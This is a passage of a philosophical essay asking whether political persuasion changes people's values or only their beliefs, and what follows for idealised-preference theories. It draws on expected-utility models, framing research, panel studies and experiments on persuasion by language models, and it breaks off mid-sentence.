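# Does Persuasion Count as Value Change? Political Argument and the Values That Idealised-Preference Theories Respect

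## The question and the terms it turns on

According to idealised-preference theories in ethics, what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, depends on what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. Thinking for longer includes listening to arguments, and arguments can change what people want. Whether such a theory respects a person's values or replaces them therefore depends on whether being persuaded by an argument counts as a change in her values.

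Suppose Ana opposes her country's inheritance tax. She thinks that it forces families to sell farms and small firms, and that parents should be free to pass on what they have earned. She also cares that a child's prospects should not depend on who her parents are, though she has never connected this with tax. One evening she argues about the tax with a friend. He tells her that it exempts most farms and family firms. He asks her to look at an inheritance from the heir's side, as a large sum received without working for it. He mentions that the party she votes for backs the tax, and he asks how her opposition fits with her view of children's prospects. Ana goes home supporting the tax.

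Ana could describe the evening in two ways. She might say that she used to care most about the freedom of parents and now cares more about equal chances, which would mean that her values changed. Or she might say that she had always cared about equal chances but had failed to see what this meant for inheritance, which would mean that she learned what her values implied. Her vote would be the same either way, but anyone who wants to act on her values has to know whether they changed that evening.

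### Values, beliefs and attitudes

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Repeatedly asking why something is good helps show the difference. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it satisfies their needs, and that this is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good. The article is about what is good, not what a given person cares about, but the same questions can sort a person's concerns. If Ana wants family firms to survive only because they provide jobs, their survival is a means for her. If she thinks it is good in itself that a family keeps what it has built, that is one of her values.

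The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes "realizer" desires, which fall between desires for means and desires for ends. In these, a person wants something because it is an instance of what she values. For example, someone who values civility may want to hold back from yelling at a drunk in the street because holding back is itself civil, not because it will bring about civility. Ana may likewise come to see a tax on large inheritances as part of fairness between children. Her support for the tax would then feel like a new principle, although it came entirely from one she already held.

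Psychologists often use the word "value" more narrowly. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a paper on how language models change their opinions, restates the psychologists' account of values as goals that guide a person's life across situations and strongly resist change. One evening could hardly change Ana's values under that definition, so choosing it would settle the question that the wider meaning leaves open.

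Beliefs differ from values in how they relate to the world. A belief, such as that the tax exempts most farms, is true if it matches the world, whereas a desire is fulfilled if the world comes to match it. New beliefs can change what a person wants without changing her values. In *Premise one* (2023), Nora Ammann, a writer on AI alignment, gives the example of a man who wants a yellow box because he likes chocolates and thinks there are some inside. When he learns that the box is empty, he stops wanting it, but he likes chocolates as much as before. If Ana had objected to the tax only because of the farms, her change of mind that evening would be of the same kind, and there would be little to discuss.

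An attitude is a stance for or against a particular policy, person or thing, and it usually rests on both beliefs and values. Ana's opposition to the tax was an attitude. Political scientists often model attitudes as a weighted sum, which Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, writes as

Attitude = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is how well or badly the person rates the object on attribute i, wᵢ is the weight she gives that attribute, and the weights add up to one. Druckman's example is a new housing development that would help the economy and harm the environment. Two people can agree about both effects and still disagree about the development because one gives the environment more weight.

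Weight is how much one value counts against another when they conflict. The model's weights, however, measure salience, and a consideration can be salient simply because someone has just mentioned it. The friend's question about children's prospects may have led Ana to rank equal chances higher permanently, or it may only have kept them on her mind for the rest of the day. The ratings also mix beliefs with values, because to rate the tax well "on fairness", Ana needs both a belief about what the tax does and a view about what is fair.

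Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or values by communicating with her, whether by good reasons or bad ones. Druckman adopts a definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which also requires that the speaker intend the effect and that the hearer keep "some measure of freedom". Argument is one kind of persuasion, and works by offering the hearer considerations to assess. Manipulation is another, and works by bypassing her judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. The same remark can work in more than one way. When the friend mentions Ana's party, Ana may treat its position as evidence, since people who share her outlook have presumably studied the tax, or she may simply not want to disagree with her own side.

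### What idealised-preference theories claim

Idealised preferences are what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as fuller information and longer reflection. Extrapolation is the procedure, real or imagined, that takes her from her present preferences to these. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* defines the view exactly, saying that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if, and because, she would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The "because" means that her idealised attitudes make the thing valuable for her, whereas on a different view a wiser person would merely be better at detecting value that was already there. The view is attractive because it allows that people can be wrong about what to want, even if nothing outside them dictates it. Present wishes can rest on ignorance, as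 with Carlsmith's Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that the puppy is an unconscious robot. They can also rest on haste and inattention, as with Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly pictured the lives it would save. A theory that took these wishes at face value would serve both men badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a practical use for the idea, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an advanced AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on.

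### The dilemma

Alfred is the easy case, because all he lacks is a fact. Cindy, another of Carlsmith's characters, is closer to Ana. She thinks the right aim is the highest possible average welfare, but if she learned more about the strange implications of that aim, she would switch to maximising total welfare. The argument would change her ultimate aim, and Carlsmith doesn't describe her as mistaken about how to achieve the old one. *On the limits of idealized values* contains eight cases meant to show the appeal of idealisation, and Carlsmith concedes that Alfred's is more or less the only one that is straightforwardly a mistake about means.

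If arguments do change values, a procedure that takes people through a long series of arguments will return different values from the ones they started with. Ana was supposed to get an answer based on what she cares about, but she gets one based on what somebody else cares about, the woman she became by hearing the arguments. It doesn't help much that this woman is better informed, because Ana can welcome the information and still object to the new priorities that came with it.

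If arguments instead only reveal values, something in Ana must have stayed fixed while her opinion reversed, and a defender of the theory has to say what it was. The natural candidate is a deeper value, such as a concern for fairness that first led her to oppose the tax and later to support it. Ammann argues that this explanation is too easy, because one can always add another layer on which nothing has changed. The man wants the yellow box for the chocolates, the chocolates for the taste, and the taste for the pleasure. Such a hierarchy fits every possible change and so explains none of them. "Ana always valued fairness" fits her coming home in support of the tax, but it would fit equally well if she had come home more opposed than ever, having decided that it is unfair to tax the same earnings twice.

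Under Ammann's own test, a real change of values must make a substantive difference to how the person reasons and acts, and it must have been possible, "in the relevant sense", for the change to go another way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may come to think that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. The child's hatred of violence does not determine which, so on this test the adult's conviction is more than a development of something the child already had. If a different friend with equally honest arguments could have made Ana a firmer opponent of the tax, then on this test her values seem to have changed.

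This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed value lies behind every change of mind, but it does not decide Ana's case. Someone adding up a column of figures could have arrived at a different total, even though only one total was correct. The test therefore depends heavily on the words "in the relevant sense", and Ammann admits that they hide much of the difficulty. To apply the test to Ana, we would need to know whether the other friend's arguments would have led her to a mistaken view or just a different one.

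We probably couldn't find out with much confidence by asking her. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that if a person believes she would want something were she rational, this belief tends to make her want it for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the new desire may instead be a realizer of an older one, such as the desire to do what is rational, and the two are hard to tell apart from the inside. She may also have no settled preference to report. In an experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, subjects chose between two bets of nearly equal expected value, and many then offered to pay more for the bet they had turned down. They seem to have had no settled preference between the two. Because the bets were so close in value, the result is weaker evidence about things people care about deeply, but someone who feels torn on a political question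 could well be in a similar position.

Carlsmith avoids the dilemma by giving up the assumption that both halves share. If a robot's goal sat in a separate slot in its machinery, we could make the robot cleverer while leaving the slot alone. He assumes that humans have no such slot. Their beliefs, values and mental habits form a tangle, which idealisation has to make coherent. On this view, Ana had no complete set of values at the start of the evening, so the argument neither replaced nor revealed one. But brainwashing and blows to the head can also make a tangle coherent, and the defender can no longer rule them out for failing to preserve the person's values. He has to say what makes one process better than another, which is no easier than saying what stayed fixed.

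### Why political argument is the hard case

Cindy considers one principle and its implications, but political arguments usually combine several kinds of appeal. In a single evening, Ana's friend gave her a fact, a new way of looking at inheritance, a reminder of her party and an appeal to principle. Researchers have studied most of these separately. For example, the way an issue is described affects which of their concerns people apply to it. In the work that Druckman reviews, people become less willing to allow a hate group's rally when they hear it described as a matter of public safety, while opponents can present the same rally as a matter of free speech.

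Loyalty can have a similar effect. Samara Klar found that Democratic parents became more supportive of social spending, regardless of the deficit, after a message reminded them of their party identity. When the message reminded them that they were parents, their opinions moved the other way. Both identities were theirs, so it is hard to say which answers were closer to what they valued.

Appeals to principle look more like discovery. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives who usually oppose environmental laws became more favourable to them when the message appealed to purity and sanctity, which they already cared about. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Commenters were slightly more likely to win over a poster if their values were close to the poster's from the outset. But a speaker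 can appeal to one of his hearers' values because it favours his conclusion, and not mention the others.

The other difficulty with politics is that the people making the arguments want a particular result. Druckman and Lawrence Jacobs obtained the private polls of Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Reagan and compared them with what the presidents said in public. The presidents used rhetoric to draw attention to the issues on which the public already favoured them. A president can do this without saying anything false, but his audience still hears considerations he chose for their effect, whereas the person in an idealised-preference theory is supposed to hear everything relevant.

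The outcome also doesn't show which route the persuader took. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a paper from 2026, describes experiments in which persuaders tried to get people to choose a certain proposal. In one version, the researchers assigned people their preferences, so a persuader had to persuade them by disclosing the right information. In another, people kept their real values, and a persuader could also succeed by changing what they cared about. In both versions, the researchers measured success by whether the person chose the persuader's proposal. Ana's friend, too, knows only that Ana now supports the tax.

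Three questions follow from her case. The first is what changed in her: a belief, the weight she gives one value against another, or something she cares about for its own sake. The second is which changes have results that other people have reason to respect. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists, and it is far from obvious whether an idealised reader should have read it. The third is where the procedure may start. Ana's concerns before the conversation came from her family, party and country, and the same arguments might have led someone with a different upbringing to a different conclusion. If so, the choice of baseline, meaning the state of the person or population from which an extrapolation begins, may affect the outcome as much as the arguments do.

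## What an argument can change: beliefs, weights or ends

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics, separates the beliefs and values that the attitude formula mixes together. To work out what an option is worth to a person, one multiplies the value she places on each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, and adds up the results:

Expected utility = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ

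Suppose Ana starts the evening thinking the tax has a 0.5 chance of making children's prospects fairer, which she values at 10, and a 0.4 chance of closing family farms, a loss she puts at 15. The units are arbitrary, and having no tax counts as zero. The tax is then worth 5 − 6 = −1 to her, so she opposes it. If her friend's fact about the exemption cuts the 0.4 to 0.2, the total becomes 5 − 3 = 2, and she supports the tax. If he never mentions farms but gets her to look at inheritance from the heir's side, and this raises the value she places on fairness from 10 to 16, the total is also 8 − 6 = 2. Two other changes would have the same result.

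| What changes in Ana | Fairness | Farms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | −1 |
| She thinks farm closures less likely | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | 2 |
| She minds farm closures less | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 | 2 |
| She cares more about fairness | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 2 |
| She thinks the tax more likely to bring fairness | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 2 |

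### What her vote leaves open

Ana's vote shows only that the total has risen above zero. If she also told us exactly how much the tax was worth to her, we would know that the total was 2, but every row except the first has that total. Each probability is multiplied by a value, so halving the probability has the same effect on the total as halving the value. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that more than one combination of beliefs and values fits everything we can observe. Alexander Rosenberg observes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that tastes and expectations together determine choice, so a choice is evidence about the pair but little evidence about either one alone.

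The usual remedy is to measure beliefs separately, with bets. If Ana will pay up to $4 for a ticket that pays $10 should the farms close, she seems to give closure a probability of 0.4. But money might matter more to her if the farms close, for example because her brother farms and would need her help. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, she would pay the same $4 while giving closure a probability of only 0.25. Economists call this state-dependent utility, and it means a bet can have the same problem as a vote.

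It can also be unclear which value changed. Because the units are arbitrary, only the ratio between two values affects how a person trades one off against the other. Raising fairness from 10 to 16 therefore has the same effect on every choice between fairness and farms as leaving fairness at 10 and lowering the loss of the farms from 15 to about 9.4. To find out whether Ana came to care more about fairness or less about farms, we would have to compare both with something else, such as money. It can be true that she changed her priorities even when there is no definite answer to whether she cares more about one or less about the other.

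### Tests that could tell the cases apart

One way to test what changed Ana's mind is to see what happens when the factual claim is corrected. A month later, she learns that her friend was wrong and that the tax exempts hardly any farms. If only that claim had persuaded her, her probability goes back to 0.4, the total goes back to −1, and she opposes the tax again. If the appeal to fairness had persuaded her, the correction makes no difference.

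The result is clear only if Ana reverts to her old view. In the original story, the friend gave her both the fact and the appeal, and if both worked, she left with a total of 8 − 3 = 5. The correction lowers the total to 2, so she still supports the tax even though the fact had moved her. Her continued support shows only that something other than the fact was enough to sustain it. The fact might also have started a change that outlasted her belief in it. Perhaps Ana was willing to think about heirs only once she had stopped worrying about farmers, and now that she has thought about them, she cannot go back to her old view.

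Some arguments change beliefs without supplying new facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe persuaders who offer an interpretation of the evidence, which hearers find more compelling the better it fits. Ana may have known for years that a neighbour's farm was sold after the owner died. If her friend persuades her that the owner's debts caused the sale, and not the tax, he has changed her belief about what the tax does without telling her about any event she hadn't heard of. This belongs with the changes in probability, although it can look like an appeal to see things differently. It can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to values, because in their model a false interpretation may fit the evidence better than the true one.

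Another test is to look at her other choices. Suppose Ana's town is considering ending a rule that gives the children of former pupils priority at its best school. She thinks ending it has a 0.3 chance of making children's prospects fairer, but would weaken the school's sense of community, a loss she puts at 4. When she valued fairness at 10, she would have opposed the change, since 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1. If she now values it at 16, she will support it, since 0.3 × 16 − 4 = 0.8. Nothing she has learned about farms is relevant to the school, so if her view of the school rule changes too, this suggests that her values changed.

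Even so, a change in a sufficiently general belief would have the same effect. If the friend convinced Ana that early advantages shape a life much more than she had supposed, she would expect both the tax and the school reform to do more for fairness. The test can therefore distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about inheritance tax, but not from a change in beliefs about how society works. The result is also unclear if her view of the school reform does not change. Her values may be the same, or she may have come to care more about fairness only in taxation.

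Economists who study advertising, elections and fund-raising have looked for other signs. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, divide explanations of persuasion into belief-based models, in which a message changes what people do by changing what they believe, and preference-based models, in which it changes what they do in some other way. Most belief-based models imply that a message should have more effect on people who are less certain to begin with. In one study they review, an extra television advertisement a week for a new yogurt had as much effect on households that had never bought it as a ten-cent price cut. Among households that had already tried the yogurt, the effect was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this difference if people learned from the advertisements what the yogurt was like.

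How much we believe a claim should also depend on who makes it. If Ana discovers that her friend works for the party that proposed the tax, she has reason to discount his claim about the exemption. His question about how her opposition fits with her own view of children's prospects doesn't depend on his honesty in the same way, because she can answer it herself. If she changes her mind back after the discovery, she was probably relying on his word.

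Other signs also suggest that persuasion has worked by something other than changing beliefs. A South African lender varied the interest rate and design of its loan offers. Adding a picture of an attractive woman raised demand about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points, although the picture said nothing about the loan. In another experiment, charity fund-raisers warned some households a day before visiting, which reduced the share of people at home by between 10 and 25 per cent. People who can ignore unwanted information have little reason to avoid it, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow infer that donations to such fund-raisers come partly from social pressure. If Ana started to avoid her friend whenever politics was likely to come up, we might suspect that his company had done more than his reasons to change her mind.

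None of these signs is conclusive. A glossy picture can be evidence that a firm has money to spend and expects to stay in business, and a feature that carries no information can still direct a person's attention to something that does. An idealised-preference theory also needs a different division from the one between belief-based and preference-based models. The belief-based class includes models of people who forget, or who hear the same report from three friends and count it three times. The preference-based class includes models of donors who give because a stranger is standing at the door, even if they haven't acquired any new value. Someone could therefore classify Ana's change as preference-based without knowing whether she had come to care about something or had only given in to pressure.

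DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a reason to care whether persuasion works through beliefs. In a simple belief-based model with one rational hearer, access to a persuader cannot leave her worse off on average, because she can allow for his motives and ignore him if necessary. When persuasion works through emotion or changes in preference, it is harder to say whether she has gained, since the answer may depend on whether we use her old or new preferences. A theorist who wants extra arguments to be harmless to the hearer would therefore prefer them to work through her beliefs.

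### Keeping something fixed

One way to guarantee this is to assume that values never change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for roughly that assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). On the usual view, they noted, rational persuasion can't resolve a dispute once it comes down to a difference in tastes. They proposed instead to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and to look for differences in prices and incomes that explain every apparent change of taste.

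Stigler and Becker can explain changes in behaviour without changes in taste because, in their model, people ultimately want "commodities", such as the enjoyment of music, which they produce for themselves from purchased goods, time and skill. Somebody who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to the stock of skill she has built up, though it would be natural to say that her taste has changed. An hour of listening now gives her more enjoyment, so each unit of enjoyment takes her less time, and people consume more of a commodity when it takes less to produce. Her desire for enjoyment relative to other things has stayed the same.

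They treat advertising in the same way. If Z is the amount of the commodity a household gets, x the quantity of the product it buys, and g the amount of the commodity it believes it gets from each unit, then

Z = g × x

and each unit of the commodity costs the product's price divided by g. An advertisement raises g. For instance, if a $100 necklace seems to a buyer to bring two units of prestige, each unit costs her $50, and if an advertisement convinces her that it brings four, each costs $25. She buys the necklace because prestige has become cheaper, and she wants prestige as much as she always did. It makes no difference to the model whether what she now believes about the necklace is true.

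When Ana's friend got her to look at inheritance from the heir's side, the value of the fairer outcome rose from 10 to 16. On Stigler and Becker's approach, we could again say that her values stayed the same: she has always valued fairness at 10 a unit, but she used to see one unit of it in that outcome and now sees 1.6. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) includes a social stock among those that affect people's choices. It builds up from the influence of others, and he uses it to explain peer pressure. It would also explain the effect of the remark about Ana's party. On this account, every part of the conversation changes what she knows, what she can do or what she has to give up to get something, but not what she ultimately wants.

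Gene Callahan, writing in Mises Daily, objected that this defines changes of taste out of existence. If he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say his tastes had changed, and he argued that relabelling the change as "consumption capital" does not make it go away. Stigler and Becker had anticipated something like this objection. They said that their assumption could not be proved directly, and that economists should choose between the two views by asking which was more productive. A change in taste can be used to explain any behaviour, whereas evidence might contradict an explanation based on a change in price or income. For example, they argued that older people adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new ways, even if their preferences are the same as those of the young.

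This is a fair defence of the assumption as a research strategy, but it gives no reason to think that Ana's values really stayed the same. Nora Ammann objects to hierarchies of desires because a deeper layer can always be added on which nothing has changed. Her objection also applies to the 1.6 units, because we have no measure of how much fairness Ana sees in an outcome apart from how strongly she now favours it. With music, by contrast, we can at least check whether a practised listener notices more in a piece, and with the necklace we can ask the buyer what she expects it to do for her.

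The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List also allow a person's preferences to change while her underlying ranking of combinations of properties that options can have stays fixed. On their account, she prefers one option to another because of its properties, and only some properties motivate her at any given time. Her preference between two options depends on how the ranking compares the motivating properties of one with those of the other.

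Ana's case involves two properties. Keeping the tax evens out children's chances, and abolishing it lets families keep what they have built. At the start of the evening, only the second motivates her when she thinks about tax, so she prefers abolition. By the end, both motivate her, and she prefers the tax because her ranking puts equal chances above family property. That ranking need not have changed. We could say that her preferences changed because a different set of reasons now moves her, and that she still weighs those reasons the same way when she has them all in view.

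This comes close to Ana's own second description, on which she had always cared about equal chances but had not connected them with inheritance. It also has testable consequences, provided we list the relevant properties in advance. If the ranking is stable, equal chances should outweigh family property whenever these are the only two properties that motivate her, and she should return to her old preference if equal chances stop motivating her. If family property sometimes outweighs equal chances instead, we would have to say either that the ranking is unstable or that a third property was involved, such as a tax being compulsory. With no limit on what counts as a property, we could always find a third one, and the stable ranking would be as hard to refute as Stigler and Becker's stable tastes.

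### Weights without new beliefs

Political psychologists have had a version of this dispute, about what happens when people change their minds because a speaker describes an issue differently. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) studied news reports of a Ku Klux Klan rally, a case like the hate group's rally in Druckman's review. They argued that viewers already care about free speech and public order, and that a report that dwells on one of these makes it more important to their opinion of the rally, even if the report tells them nothing new about rallies. This matches the row in the table above in which Ana comes to care more about fairness, or the one in which she minds farm closures less.

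Several researchers in this tradition go further and define framing as adding no new information. They count a message that changes minds by supplying new beliefs as ordinary persuasion. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, argues that this confuses a message with its effects. A viewer who has often worried about disorder at rallies may give that worry more weight after watching the report. Another who has never thought of rallies as a threat to order may learn from the same report that there is something to worry about. It would be odd to say that only one of them saw the frame. Slothuus therefore uses experiments to find out which process occurs in which people. In his own experiment, both processes occurred among moderately informed people and among those with weak political values, but the frames did not change the opinions of people with strong values.

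If that result holds more widely, a change in weights may be weaker evidence of a person's values than it first seems. Framing worked on people whose relevant values were weak, and they are also the least likely to have a settled view of how much each value should count. However, Slothuus measured reactions to political messages, not lifelong commitments, so longer or better arguments could still sway people with strong values.

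"Importance" may also mean something different in these studies from what it means in the question about Ana. Nelson and his colleagues say that a frame makes some considerations seem more relevant to the issue. Relevance is partly a matter of fact. If Ana learns that most large fortunes in her country are inherited, equal chances become more relevant to the tax, even if she cares about them no more than before. Or "importance" may mean only salience, like the weights in Druckman's formula, and that too can increase without Ana caring more about equal chances. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on linguistic framing, point out that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Ana could reconsider the tax from the point of view of a parent who has saved all her life, and then from the heir's. If fairness still counts for as much as it did that evening, it is harder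 to attribute the change to how her friend described the tax.

### Discovery or convention

Ana began to lean towards the tax when she looked at inheritance from the heir's side, and researchers would describe this step differently. Stigler and Becker would say that she now sees more of what she already wanted. For Nelson and his colleagues, one consideration gained weight. On Dietrich and List's account, a new property came to motivate her, but her ranking of properties did not change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow would first ask whether she had learned anything, and if she hadn't, they would classify it as a change in preferences.

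Stigler and Becker insist that advertising changes prices and leaves tastes alone, and in places they describe it as changing what households believe. DellaVigna and Gentzkow nevertheless classify Stigler and Becker's model as preference-based because advertising enters the utility function directly, though they admit that this stretches the terminology. Economists can evidently agree on a set of equations and still disagree about whether the persuasion those equations describe changes beliefs or preferences.

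This suggests that the line between the two is at least partly a convention. Writing 16 as 1.6 × 10 changes nothing that Ana will do, and without a separate measure of the 1.6, no experiment could show that one way of writing it is right and the other wrong. But some of what the tests reveal is a matter of fact under any convention, such as whether Ana would go back to opposing the tax if she learned that the exemption was a myth, and whether she now sees the school's admission rule differently. People who disagree about what to call her change of mind can still agree on these facts.

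Where to draw the line between a change in values and a change in something else depends on the purpose. Stigler and Becker wanted predictions, and for that it may be best to keep values fixed and look for changes elsewhere. An idealised-preference theory is supposed to tell us whether Ana at the end of the process speaks for Ana at the beginning. If its defender adopts the convention that values never change, the answer is yes whatever happens to her, even if her friend wears her down until she agrees with him. The theory's promise to respect her values is then worth very little to her, because no treatment of her could break it.

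A more useful line would follow the tests. We could say that Ana's beliefs changed to the extent that correcting her facts would undo the change, and that her values changed to the extent that the change survives both correction and looking at the matter from other sides, and shows up in other choices where the same concern is at stake. This is still a convention, but how it applies to Ana depends on facts about her. It also leaves some cases unclear. If her new concern for fairness survived every correction but never extended beyond inheritance, it would be neither clearly a new value nor clearly a new belief.

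### When the argument supplies the end

In every version of her story, Ana cared about children's prospects before her friend spoke. But some arguments seem to leave people caring about something that previously did not matter to them at all. Suppose Ben buys the cheapest chicken in the shop. A colleague describes how the birds live and asks what difference between a bird's pain and a dog's could justify treating them so differently. Ben can't think of one. From then on he wants the birds spared for their own sake, and he pays more for his food even when nobody will know.

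In expected-utility terms, the value Ben assigns to the birds' suffering is no longer zero. If the chance that they suffer is 0.9, their suffering at first contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0 to his decision. If he then values it at −6, it contributes −5.4. No change in the probability could have produced this result, because any probability multiplied by zero is zero. So here, unusually, the formula seems to rule out an explanation through beliefs.

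It does so only if the value really was zero. Ben may always have valued suffering at −6, wherever it occurred, but assumed that birds don't feel pain. The earlier contribution would then have been 0 × −6, which is also zero, and the colleague only corrected a mistake about birds. Asking Ben what he used to believe would help. If he says he knew that birds feel pain and didn't care, the second account fails. Many people in his position would probably say they had never thought about it, which fits both accounts.

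Each of the models can describe what happened to Ben, but each description has a flaw. On Stigler and Becker's approach, we would look for some commodity that he wanted all along, perhaps the sense of being a decent person, and treat kindness to birds as a newly discovered way of producing it. That makes the birds a means, although Ben wants them spared for their own sake. Calling the change preference-based is accurate, but it puts Ben in the same class as a man who took out a loan because of a photograph. Nelson and his colleagues write about considerations that people already hold, and a frame cannot increase the weight of a consideration Ben never held. Slothuus's model allows for new considerations, but he defines a consideration as any reason to favour or oppose something, so a new fact and a new end would enter Ben's opinion in the same way.

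Dietrich and List's account fits better, since it allows a property that had not motivated Ben to begin motivating him. But their stable ranking must then have compared cheap food with the pain of birds before he cared about that pain. The ranking may have existed all along, or Ben may equally have worked out how to weigh the two only after he began to care, in which case we have projected the result backwards. We cannot tell which from his earlier choices, because the ranking of a property has no effect on choice while the property is inactive.

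Perhaps the most natural description is that Ben extended an old concern to birds. He cared about the pain of dogs and saw no relevant difference between dogs and birds. This explains why the colleague's question moved him when a bare command to care about birds would not have. But consistency required only that Ben treat the two kinds of pain alike, and he could also have done that by deciding that the pain of dogs matters no more than he had thought the pain of birds did. The argument doesn't determine which change he should make, and a full account of his values before the conversation might not either, if it lists only what he cared about and how much.

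## What political arguments change in practice

Ben came to care about the birds for their own sake after a single conversation. If arguments often had this effect, surveys that ask the same adults the same questions over several years should find many people whose answers change and stay changed. They find some, but fewer than one might expect from how often answers differ between one interview and the next.

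### How much people change when nobody is arguing

Sociologists have two main models of how adults' opinions change. In the active updating model, people revise their views when they meet new information and keep the revised views until something else changes them. In the settled dispositions model, people form lasting dispositions early in life, and their later survey answers vary around these without changing them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared the two models in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, using General Social Survey panels of American adults who were each interviewed three times between 2006 and 2014.

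Suppose Ana rates the inheritance tax at 2 out of 10 in her first interview and at 6 in her second. If she has updated, the 2 is out of date, and 6 is now her view and the best guess at what she will say in the third interview. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally imperfect readings of it, and the best guess is about 4. So once we know people's second answers, their first answers should still help to predict their third if they have settled dispositions, but not if they have updated. Kiley and Vaisey tested this on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The pattern was complicated, but it fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than updating.

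Longer panels find more real change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panel studies and found strong support for the claim that people change persistently over their lives, partly depending on their earlier experiences. These lasting changes were still small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the dispute to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. The two sides give similar answers to the second question. Some people make large shifts, but on most matters lasting change in adulthood is slow.

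Panel studies of this kind cover attitudes, beliefs, values and habits together, so they are only indirect evidence about values. Research on values specifically also finds change. Setionago's *How your personal values change as you age* (2026) describes a large study in which people's values shifted in predictable ways as they got older. But arguments are unlikely to have caused this shift, because most people go through it at about the same age, and people of the same age have heard very different arguments. Growing older, or the things that tend to happen at a given age, would explain it better.

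Over days rather than years, change is hard to tell from noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, their past drinking and their past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

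On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair of patients between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, even though nobody had tried to persuade them. They were most consistent when almost every consideration favoured one patient, and least consistent when several considerations favoured each. People who took longer to choose were, if anything, slightly less consistent, even after allowing for how hard they found the choice.

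Some of this is probably inattention. But Keswani and colleagues also found that many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and they offer two explanations. The participants may have tired and fallen back on whatever they thought mattered most, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers are the better guide to their values. The choices fit either explanation, for the same reason that Ana's vote fits several combinations of beliefs and values.

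A persuasion experiment therefore needs a control group, since some people would have changed their answers anyway. The kidney study also suggests that when considerations conflict, many people have no precise weights that an argument could replace. If Ana would have answered a close question differently on Thursday without hearing any argument, a different answer after talking to her friend is weak evidence that he changed her values.

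### What persuasion experiments measure

Most experiments on political persuasion measure attitudes, and researchers usually define persuasion in terms of attitudes too. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes persuasion as altering someone's "belief, position or opinion on a specific matter", which leaves values out. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* likewise measures support for proposed policies.

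Some patterns in attitudes are nevertheless evidence of what lies behind them. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock found that when different groups receive the same information, their attitudes move in the same direction and by similar amounts. If supporters of the inheritance tax rate it at 70 and opponents at 30, an argument might move them to 75 and 35. The groups are still as far apart as before, so whatever divides them seems to remain.

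Under the expected-utility formula, the same change in belief has a larger effect on people who care more about the farms. If an argument lowers everyone's estimate of the chance of farm closures by 0.2, the tax becomes 3 points more attractive to someone who puts the loss of the farms at 15, but only 1 point more attractive to someone who puts it at 5. Similar movements therefore suggest either that the two groups care about farms to a similar degree and disagree about something else, or that their beliefs moved by different amounts. An appeal to fairness that made everyone care slightly more about it could also produce this pattern without changing any belief about farms, so similar movements are not clear evidence that an argument changed beliefs and left values alone.

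By contrast, when experiments correct people's factual mistakes, people often accept the correction but hardly change their views on policy. As in Ana's case, other considerations may have been enough to sustain those views.

Conversations with language models move attitudes much further than this, perhaps because they supply many considerations at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a policy stance, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, agreement was 9.4 points higher afterwards than in a control group that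 had no persuasive conversation.

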